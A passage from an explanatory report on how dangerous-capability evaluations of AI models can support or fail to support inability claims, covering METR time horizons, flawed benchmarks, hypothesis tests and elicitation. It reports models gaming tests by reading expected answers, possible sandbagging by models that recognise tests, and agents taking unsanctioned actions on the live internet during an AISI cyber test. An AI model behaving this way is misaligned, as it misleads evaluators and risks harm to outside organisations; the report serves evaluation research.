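| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The lowest of the three figures is about a day and a half of work, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under METR's usual rule. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement.

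There is a reasonable case for each rule. A model that reads the expected answer hasn't written the software, so counting the run as a success would credit it with work it didn't do. But counting it as a failure treats the model as unable to do something it may not have tried, which makes an inability claim look better supported than it is. Applying Harding and Sharadin's test of trying would mean discarding the run. When METR discarded such runs, it had no data left on several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

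The best way to handle runs in which the model cheated depends on the claim being tested. For a claim about software engineering, testers can close the loophole and rerun the task. For a claim about hacking, obtaining hidden files is itself the skill in question, so testers should record it as a success at a different task. METR also suspects that the wording of its prompts and instructions affected how often the model cheated, so clearer instructions might have saved some of the runs lost to cheating.

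METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on the test it had set out to run.

### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that developers have widely used to compare models. Each task comes from a real bug or feature request in an open-source project. The model sees the description and the existing code, writes a change, and succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests.

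Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. This may have been partly due to flawed tasks rather than limits in the models' abilities. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

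The most common fault was a test that required details the description never mentioned. In one task the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a programmer who fixed the problem but chose another name for the function would fail. Other tests checked for features beyond those in the description. In one task the description covered a single mathematical bug, but the tests also covered two others that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

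These flaws make models look less capable than they are. Judging by the audit, about 82 of the 500 tasks were extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly, so a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge might score only about 84%. The best model was already within a few points of that. A claim that it lacked the ability, if based on its remaining failures, would have rested mostly on faults in the tests.

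OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken too. Models must have passed some of these broken tasks, because the best score on the 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%, and the highest possible score would otherwise be about 70%. Human reviewers thought the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was that their tests checked too little, so incomplete work could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, which led another testing company to drop the benchmark.

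Dangerous-capability tests can have the same faults, and fewer outsiders can check for them. Testers can catch many of these faults by reading failed attempts and asking whether an expert would have accepted the work. Gekker and colleagues also recommend using several overlapping tests of each skill, so that a hidden assumption in one test doesn't determine the result.

### Contamination

GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the description didn't mention, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the option from the project's release notes. This is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI found signs of it in models from three companies. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could repeat details of one task and its solution when given little more than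 the task's identification number.

Contamination raises scores, so it mainly produces false alarms. If a model fails even though it has seen the answer, that is, if anything, stronger evidence of inability. But a high average on leaked tasks may hide failure on new ones, so testers cannot tell whether the model would be dangerous when it cannot rely on memory.

Preventing a model from remembering or looking up the answer can make a test less realistic. Gekker and colleagues describe a task in which a model has to find a flaw in some code. If the flaw is in the training data, the model may simply remember it. If the testers choose a published flaw that isn't in the training data, the model can look it up online. Turning off the internet prevents this, but the test then no longer matches the conditions of a real attack. New, unpublished tasks avoid this difficulty but take more work. Testers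 can also disguise an old task, which Gekker and colleagues would accept if recognising the old task is harder than solving the disguised version. They admit that this is difficult to check in practice.

### Written tests in place of laboratory work

In biology and chemistry, testers often use written questions because they are cheap and safe. One well-known set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A model earns the same mark for a correct answer whether it understood the subject, ruled out the wrong options or guessed.

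Failure on such a test can still support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If a harmful procedure requires certain knowledge, a model that reliably gets questions about that knowledge wrong can't be the source of it. This argument was more useful when models did badly on these tests. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge.

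High marks on a written test don't show that a model can get a novice through an experiment. Laboratory work also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, much of which people learn by watching experiments go wrong. CSIS describes a project in which researchers used specialised models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 working viruses. The screening required expert researchers and a full laboratory, and a written test doesn't measure the ability to do it. Trials with human participants come closer to the real task, but they are much slower and more expensive.

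### Tests that have become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. Such a benchmark can still show that a weaker model lacks a capability, but it can't show this for the best models, because they pass almost all of it.

AISI's set of short cyber tasks had almost reached this point by May 2026. The longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process. GPT-5.5 completed five every time under the limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it. METR was also running short of long tasks, with only five of its 228 taking people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

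To support a claim that a model can't cause a particular harm, testers need a task that the model fails and that is no harder than causing the harm. As models improve, fewer such tasks remain, and the remaining ones are closer to real attacks and take more work to build. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding defenders who can detect and counter the model, and notes that this makes tests much more complex. AISI spent five months designing and building the cybersecurity test Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

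METR has looked for harder tasks in work that a computer can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the longer, more open-ended tasks that METR added in November 2026. Models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests with automatic marking favour tidy problems and so exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work.

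Naam may be right about ordinary work, but failures on open-ended tasks support the claim that a model can't cause a particular harm only if that harm requires the same kind of judgement. An intruder on a network gets quick, clear feedback, because a stolen password either opens the next machine or doesn't. A model's poor judgement of philosophical arguments is therefore little reason to think it can't break into a network.

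## Setting a success rate and testing whether a model falls below it

A model that rarely succeeds at a task can still be dangerous if an attacker can spot failures quickly and try again, as an intruder can with stolen passwords. Testers therefore have to set a success-rate threshold, written p0, below which they will say that the model can't do the task. Their choice of p0 depends on assumptions about the attacker, and they need statistics to show that a model falls below it.

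### How many attempts the attacker gets

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker with 50 attempts succeeds at least once about 39% of the time.

Testers choose p0 by working backwards from the overall chance of success they will tolerate. Suppose an actor can make 50 attempts, and the developer will accept a 5% chance that at least one succeeds. Then p0 = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/50), or about 0.10%.

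This calculation assumes that an attacker loses little from a failed attempt and can recognise a success. A thief can tell when he has the file, but someone with 50 recipes for a toxin, one of which works, has to test them in a laboratory to find out which, so the extra recipes help him much less.

If the first failure would expose the attacker, only the single-attempt success rate p matters, and p0 is the tolerated 5%. Many cases fall between certain exposure and no risk of it. If each failure carries a chance d of capture, and the attacker keeps trying until he succeeds or is caught, his overall chance of success is p / (p + (1 − p)d). With d at 10% and the same 5% tolerance, p0 is about 0.52%.

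p0 also depends on the number of attackers. Twenty people with 50 attempts each make 1,000 attempts in total, which lowers p0 to about 0.005%. Nobody knows how many people will try, and a wrong guess can change p0 by a factor of ten or more.

Attempts may also not be independent. As *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* explains, the chance of success over k attempts has to be calculated for each problem separately and then averaged. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of attempts on average. If it has a 1% chance against every network, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts on the same network succeeds is 39%. If it always breaks into one network in a hundred and never breaks into the rest, 50 attempts on the same network do no better than one. But an attacker who doesn't care which network he enters can raise his chance back to 39% by trying a different network each time.

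### The same model at 50% and 80% reliability

METR's time horizons show how much a statement about ability depends on the success rate it uses. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% horizon, which METR later tried to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length. The model's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

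A model's time horizon can differ greatly between the 50% and 80% success thresholds. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80% (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). The 50% figure was a record, but the 80% figure was about the same as for older models. METR (2026) later re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error.

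Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls the 50% level arbitrary and says it doesn't address reliable performance. He is right when the question is whether to delegate work to a model. But a claim that a model can't do a task needs a success threshold well below 50%, and at a lower success rate the same model can complete longer tasks. METR's curve is symmetrical when task lengths are on a logarithmic scale, so the 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.5 imply a 20% horizon of about 52 hours. That is an extrapolation well beyond what METR could measure reliably.

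More recent values are less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), mentions the difficulty in its full title, which continues "and are getting harder to measure".

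METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A 1% horizon would be at least as hard to measure, since it would require very long tasks and hundreds of runs.

### Testing whether the rate is below p0

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treat a negative finding as a one-sided hypothesis test. The testers begin by assuming that the model's success rate is p0 or higher. They give up that assumption only if the model does so badly that the assumption becomes hard to believe. The test has four steps:

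1. Choose p0, the number of trials n, and the error rate α, which is the largest acceptable chance of clearing a model whose true rate is p0 or higher. At 95% confidence, α is 5%.
2. Run the trials and count the successes.
3. Calculate the chance of seeing that many successes or fewer if the true rate were exactly p0.
4. If that chance is no more than α, conclude that the rate is below p0. Otherwise, draw no conclusion.

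The third step only needs to use p0 itself, because a higher success rate would make so few successes even less likely. The 5% in α is the risk that the test misleads the testers. It is separate from the 5% in the example of the 50 attempts, which is the chance of harm from a model exactly at the threshold.

Team B had three successes in 100 attempts. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of three or fewer successes would be 0.8%, so Team B can conclude that the rate is below 10%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance would be 26%, so Team B can't conclude that the rate is below 5%. Team B can rule out rates above about 7.6%, which is the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound.

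The calculation is simpler when every trial fails. The chance of n failures at rate p0 is (1 − p0)^n, and setting this at or below α gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p0).

For small p0 at 95% confidence, n is roughly 3 divided by p0, which is known as the rule of three. The exact formula gives Team A's limit of 26% for ten trials without a success. A threshold of 1% needs 299 such trials.

The threshold for the attacker with 50 attempts is about 0.10%, and showing that a model falls below it takes about 2,920 trials without a success. The table applies the same formula to the other attackers, with a 5% overall chance of success for each.

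| Attacker | p0 | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 59 |
| Unlimited attempts, 10% chance of capture after each failure | 0.52% | 571 |
| 50 attempts | 0.10% | about 2,920 |
| 1,000 attempts | 0.005% | about 58,400 |

With these tolerances, testers need about 58 trials without a success for each attempt the attacker can make. For an attacker with 50 attempts, they would need about 2,900 such trials. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten runs on its 32-step range, so testing a similar model to this standard would take nearly 300 times as many.

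### Tasks with several steps

Models often have very low success rates on long tasks because they have to get every step right. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* gives the example of a task with five independent steps. A model that succeeds at each step 30% of the time completes the whole task in 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, of attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 70%, the model completes the task in about 17% of attempts.

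The paper sets its threshold for effective impossibility at a success rate of about 2.3%, the upper bound implied by no successes in 128 attempts. The model with a 0.24% success rate would meet that standard about 73% of the time by failing all 128 attempts. But an attacker who used it for 1,000 attempts would have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. The threshold is reasonable for studying how training changes a model's reasoning, but it is too high to support a claim that such an attacker would fail.

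Testers can sometimes reduce the number of trials by testing each step of a task separately. Suppose the harm requires three steps in order, and testers start some runs with the earlier steps already done. If they show that the model succeeds at each step less than 10% of the time, its rate for the whole task is below 0.1%. This takes 29 trials without a success for each step, or 87 in all, whereas testing the whole task at that threshold takes 2,995. The 95% confidence still holds. A model with an overall rate of 0.1% or more would have to succeed at one or more of the steps at least 10% of the time, and it would have at most a 5% chance of failing all 29 trials of such a step.

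The shortcut works only if the model is bad at all three steps, every route to the harm goes through those steps, and the prepared starting points resemble the positions the model would reach on its own.

### Allowing for an occasional success

Requiring no successes takes the fewest trials, but models well below the threshold often fail the test. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has about a one in four chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials. Testers would then be unable to conclude that its rate is below 1%.

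A test's power is the chance that it clears a model whose true success rate is below the threshold, and a power curve shows how that chance changes with the true rate. Testers can increase the power by running more trials and allowing a few successes. All three tests in the table use a p0 of 1%, and each wrongly clears a model at that rate no more than 5% of the time.

| Trials | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 0.1% |
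|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 773 | 3 | 46% | 99% |

It is hard to show with any of these tests that a model's success rate is below the threshold p0 when it is only just below. A developer therefore benefits when the rate is far below p0, and needs to roughly estimate the gap before deciding how many trials to run.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests and power curves of this kind and apply them to published results. They find that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. In the extreme case, an evaluation has no power at all. Team A's ten runs, for example, could not have supported the claim that the success rate was below 10%, whatever their outcome. The model tested in such an evaluation may really be incapable, but the result can't establish that.

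### Stopping a test early

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, which doesn't require testers to fix the number of trials in advance. It is a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible success rates after every trial. When the capability is absent, the sequential test uses up to 40% fewer trials on average, with the same guarantees.

Suppose the dangerous rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.1%. Each failure is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so it adds about 0.009 to a running score. Each success is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so it subtracts about 2.3. The testers clear the model if the score reaches about 2.9 and stop without clearing it if the score falls to about −2.25. These limits give roughly a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 1% and a 10% chance of failing to clear one whose true rate is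 0.1%.

A model that never succeeds reaches the upper limit after 320 trials, about a third fewer than the 473 that a fixed test with similar error rates requires. If the model succeeds once along the way, it must fail about 254 more times to reach the limit.

The saving can't reduce the number of trials needed to clear a model below the number given by the zero-success formula. A model with a 1% success rate fails 298 times in a row slightly more than 5% of the time, so any test that cleared models after 298 straight failures would exceed its 5% error limit. For the actor with 50 attempts, testers still need at least about 2,920 trials to clear a model, however they arrange them.

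Testers also have to choose the stopping rule beforehand. Suppose they plan 299 trials, see a success, extend the test to 473, see another and extend it to 628, each time applying the rule for a test of fixed size. A model with a success rate of exactly 1% would pass at one of those three points about 9% of the time instead of 5%. Some methods allow testers to check the results whenever they like, but according to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, these methods detect fewer real effects at a given sample size than a test planned for that size.

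### Several capabilities at once

A developer usually tests for several dangerous capabilities, and each test is another chance to make a mistake. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* simulates a school district that compares two groups of pupils on 20 outcomes. Without correction, the chance of at least one false finding was 64%. The Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests, reduced this to about 5%, but the district then found, on average, only about 1.3 of the three real effects.

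In a test for dangerous capabilities, a false finding means wrongly clearing a model. If a model sits exactly at the threshold for ten unrelated capabilities and testers use an α of 5% for each, they have a 40% chance of wrongly clearing it on at least one. The Bonferroni correction lowers α to 0.5% for each test, so with a threshold of 1%, testers need 528 trials without a success per capability instead of 299.

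Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a correction based on the Simes test, which ranks the results by strength and compares each with a different limit. It is less strict than Bonferroni, but in its basic form it tests all the capabilities jointly, so a positive result shows that at least one is below its threshold but not which one.

Whether a correction is necessary depends on what the developer intends to claim. If it plans to claim that the model has none of the ten capabilities, and to do so only if all ten tests come out clean, it needs no correction. If the model did have one of the capabilities, the test for that one would come out clean at most 5% of the time. The developer does need the correction if, for example, seven tests come out clean and it announces those seven, because it is then making seven separate claims chosen for their good results.

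### Comparing two models and bounding one

Developers often report that a new model is safer than the last one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, distinguishes this from the claim that one model's rate is below a limit. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its faults. The preprint is mainly about how often models give harmful answers, which is a tendency rather than a capability, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

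Suppose the old model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and the new one to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model. To show that a single model's rate is below 1%, they need to run 299 prompts and get no harmful answers. Comparing two models takes more prompts because both rates are uncertain and the difference between them is small.

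AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, therefore has only a 23% chance of detecting that improvement, but it is large enough to support the 1% bound. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts, the upper bound on its harmful-answer rate is 0.57%. Of the eight such test sets Kaur examined, none reached 80% power for the comparison, but seven were large enough to support the bound.

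The same test sets are much too small for rarer harms. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would give none on the whole of AdvBench about 59% of the time. Testing whether a model falls below a 0.1% threshold requires 2,995 prompts with no harmful answers, and the largest of the eight sets has 2,100 prompts.

Kaur also asks how much a result should change the testers' beliefs. At 520 prompts, a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, is about 14 times as likely from a model with a 0.5% rate as from one with a 1% rate, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. Even one harmful answer would favour the lower rate, because a model at 1% would give about five. If the rates are instead 0.05% and 0.1%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer model, so it provides almost no evidence, and a single harmful answer would be more informative.

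These figures depend on comparing a rate with half that rate, which suits a developer that claims to have halved a risk. For an inability claim, it is more natural to compare the dangerous rate with a rate close to zero. This roughly halves the number of trials needed for the same strength of evidence, but that number is still inversely proportional to the dangerous rate.

The strength of evidence required should depend on how bad a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The regulator needs 915 clean trials at a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 at 0.01%. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as a practical limit and argues that below a certain rate developers should stop enlarging their tests and rely on other evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that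 any particular chemical or biological harm is that rare, since the rates are largely unmeasured.

### Repeated runs of the same task

All of these numbers assume independent trials. But testers usually run each task many times, and a model that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason.

Suppose testers run ten tasks 30 times each and see no successes. These 300 runs would be enough to exclude a success rate of 1% if they were independent, but correlation between runs of the same task reduces the information they provide. The standard correction, the design effect, is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is that correlation. With ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 300 runs provide roughly as much information as 300 / 15.5, or about 19, independent trials, which is too few to exclude a rate of 1%.

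More runs of the same ten tasks would hardly help, because with that correlation the total can never exceed the equivalent of 20 independent trials. Running 300 different tasks once each would avoid the problem, but it would require writing that many tasks.

The beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate differ from task to task, gives an upper bound of about 7% for this example, far above the 1% calculated from the raw count of runs. This method is better than putting the 19 into the zero-success formula, which would give a bound of about 15%. Kaur warns against using the formula this way because the exact bound applies only to a whole number of independent trials, and the design effect is an approximation.

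The testers can't learn the correlation from these results, because runs that all fail show no variation. They have to estimate it from other models or from easier tasks, or assume a high value to be safe.

METR's results suggest that the correlation between runs of the same task can be large. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded about half the time on the mixed tasks, the correlation was roughly 0.67, and METR's six runs of each task provided about as much information as 1.4 independent runs.

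Repeated runs are less of a problem when the claim is only about one task. Team B's 100 attempts are a fair sample of what the model does on that practice network, provided each run starts fresh. If Team B generalizes to company networks, the 100 attempts count as a single cluster.

Published reports often omit the information needed to make the correction. Kaur describes Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 harmful prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but counted prompts, so the figures give the share of prompts that could produce a bad response rather than the share of responses that were bad. Kaur reviewed nine such documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and total outcomes, and none that gave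 the correlation.

Counting attempts is the same problem when the attackers are human. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, choosing each after reading the previous reply, has made one attempt in Kaur's terms. A second attempt would need a different person, or the same person with no memory of the first.

### What more trials can't repair

A bound on the success rate applies only to the kinds of task the testers sampled. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model which answers 60% of the questions in a standard set will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from a standard set. A model could fail every task in the test and still succeed at most of the tasks an attacker cares about, and repeating the test tasks more times would not rule that out.

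*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, studies when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. It finds that, for models that have to work in several environments, the number of tests needed depends on a measure of how spread out the environments are. Testers therefore need to know something about how tested and untested tasks are related before generalising from one to the other.

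Kaur tried to measure how harmful test prompts differ from real ones by comparing AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This shows that the tests don't represent ordinary use, but most ordinary users aren't attackers. A comparison with a large collection of real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no public one.

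Repeating trials also doesn't fix weak elicitation. If a poor prompt keeps the model's success rate at zero, 2,920 trials without a success show that the rate is low with that prompt, but an attacker with a better prompt would have a different rate. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model that testers know has the capability. Failing to find the capability in the new model is informative if the testers' method finds it in the reference model nine times out of ten and almost never in a model without it, but means little if the method usually misses it in the reference model. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such reference models, but almost none report how often their methods succeed on them. Even a method that works well on the reference model could mislead testers if the new model recognises the test and holds back while the reference model doesn't.

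## Prompts, tools and computing budget during the test

Testers can raise a model's success rate without changing its weights by improving the prompt. The rate also depends on how they treat refusals, which tools and scaffold they give the model, how many attempts and how much computing they allow, and whether a person helps it. An attacker may have more or fewer resources than the testers, so testers have to decide which kind of attacker they are simulating before they choose the settings.

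### Human adversaries and the model itself

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting, fine-tuning or scaffolding it. Generalisation-bounding elicitation estimates the worst the model itself might do if something it encounters in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour.

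To estimate the most a human adversary could get the model to do, the developer compares the red team's labour and skill with the adversary's. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the likely lone terrorists combined, and its members are probably more skilled. If the team can't get the model to do the task, the terrorists probably can't either. The team is weaker than the whole community working on openly available models, but both the team and the terrorists can read the methods that community publishes. The developer has to repeat the test as methods improve. It can respond to a bad result only while its software stays secure on its own servers.

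This comparison doesn't show what the model might do by itself. If a model holds back during tests, a red team of any size could fail to bring out its full ability. Redwood Research proposes replacing the untrusted model with one built to behave at least as dangerously as the real one might in deployment. A developer may need to substitute both a red team for the user and a deliberately hostile model for the untrusted one. Most experiments on prompts, scaffolds and budgets measure how far a model's score rises when testers help it, so they are better evidence about human adversaries than about a model that hides its ability.

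### Prompts and examples

A prompt can lower a score by leaving out something that a competent user would add. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) list facts that testers can put in every prompt, such as the current date and an explanation of how the tools work. Testers can also ask the model to plan or to divide the task into parts, or show it a worked example.

Instructions suited to working with a user can hinder a model that is working alone. When METR ran GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's software for programming with a model, the model often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. METR thought telling such agents not to give up early might improve their results moderately.

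### Refusals

METR's guidelines class a refusal as a spurious failure, meaning one that testers can easily fix and that is unrelated to the model's underlying capability. Other spurious failures include a model wrongly claiming that it can't use the internet, or doing half the job and suggesting that somebody else finish it. Testers may fix the problem and run the task again, patch the failure and let the model continue, or count the run as a success.

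These choices can produce very different scores. The earlier model that refused 90 of 100 requests to exploit software flaws scored 4% with refusals counted as failures and 40% with them left out. Counting them as successes would give it 94%. That figure can't understate the model's skill on those flaws, so it is safe to use in an inability claim, but it is too pessimistic to be very useful. Running the 90 refused tasks on a helpful-only version of the model would replace the assumption about refusals with measured results.

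Testers who have only the version of a model that refuses dangerous requests can make claims about the product and about users who can't get round its refusals, but not about someone with a working jailbreak or a stolen copy of the weights.

### Tools and scaffolds

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, cites early research that found testers could improve a model without retraining it, with gains comparable to using five to twenty times as much computing in training.

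METR (2024) got a more modest result in its own early experiment, which ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks. With a simple scaffold, the raw model scored 5%, and a version that OpenAI had trained further scored 30%. METR then added tools, better prompts and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Two public scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

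More recent results also vary. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a set of research and reasoning tasks for AI assistants. One scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before it started. Starace tested five models and planned three attempts at each question.

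The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by 28 percentage points after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. With those runs included, the gap was 14 points. For GPT-5.5, it was 6. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold, and the results contradicted this. But all the models ran with their reasoning modes off, and the ReAct scaffold had different tools from the other two, so the tools may account for part of the gap.

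METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that replacing METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models had almost no effect. When METR resampled its data many times, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5%.

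Together with Project Naptime's jump from 5% to 100%, these results suggest that repairing a poor set-up raises scores far more than replacing a good one. Testers can't tell from a single score whether their set-up is good. ReAct is a standard scaffold, yet Opus 4.7 did badly with it on Starace's harder questions. Testers should therefore run at least two quite different scaffolds before they report that a model fails.

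Realistic tools also carry risks. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's account of a cyber test in July 2026 that used models without their safety filters. In 122 attempts at two challenges, AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. The agents' attempts against real organisations failed, and AISI knew of no harm. Cutting off internet access would have prevented these actions but made the test less realistic.

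### Repeated attempts and feedback

An attacker who makes more attempts is more likely to succeed, and testers can account for this by letting the model submit several answers within a run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study by AISI researchers, let six models do so on five benchmarks. In one condition the model was told after each submission whether its answer was right, and in the other it was told only that the answer had been saved.

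On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission raised the share of runs with a correct answer by 25 percentage points with feedback and by 9 without it. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the gains were about 8 points with feedback and about 5 without it, and the effect of feedback wasn't statistically significant.

In both conditions, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. This is fair for an attacker who can recognise a success, but it overstates what someone with a dozen untested toxin recipes could do. For such an attacker, testers should score only the one answer that the model, or a person with the same knowledge as the attacker, would pick.

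Testers can also use the same amount of computing for one long run or several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a single run was right 42% of the time, while at least one of ten runs sharing the same total budget was right 61% of the time. On FrontierMath the figures were 63% and 65%, and three of the newer models did worse when the budget was split, because each run needed more computing to make progress. Testers who use only one arrangement may therefore miss successes that the other would produce.

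### Token and time budgets

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can process in a run. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in long runs the scaffold replaces earlier work with a summary. Without these summaries, a larger token budget might not help much. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measured how much models gained on average when AISI raised the budget above the usual level.

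| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

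The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, hardly rose even when the starting budget was very small. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit.

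Token budgets have a large effect on hacking tasks, which give a model many chances to check its work. In AISI's short cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The longest of these tasks takes an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

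AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the most relevant to danger. Newer models also gain more from large budgets than older ones do, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may be too low to show what this year's can do.

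Large token budgets are not very expensive. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A limit of 2.5 million tokens is therefore a poor match for what a criminal would spend if they expected to make thousands of dollars from an intrusion. Cost becomes a problem when testers need hundreds of runs on each of many tasks.

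### Expert help during a run

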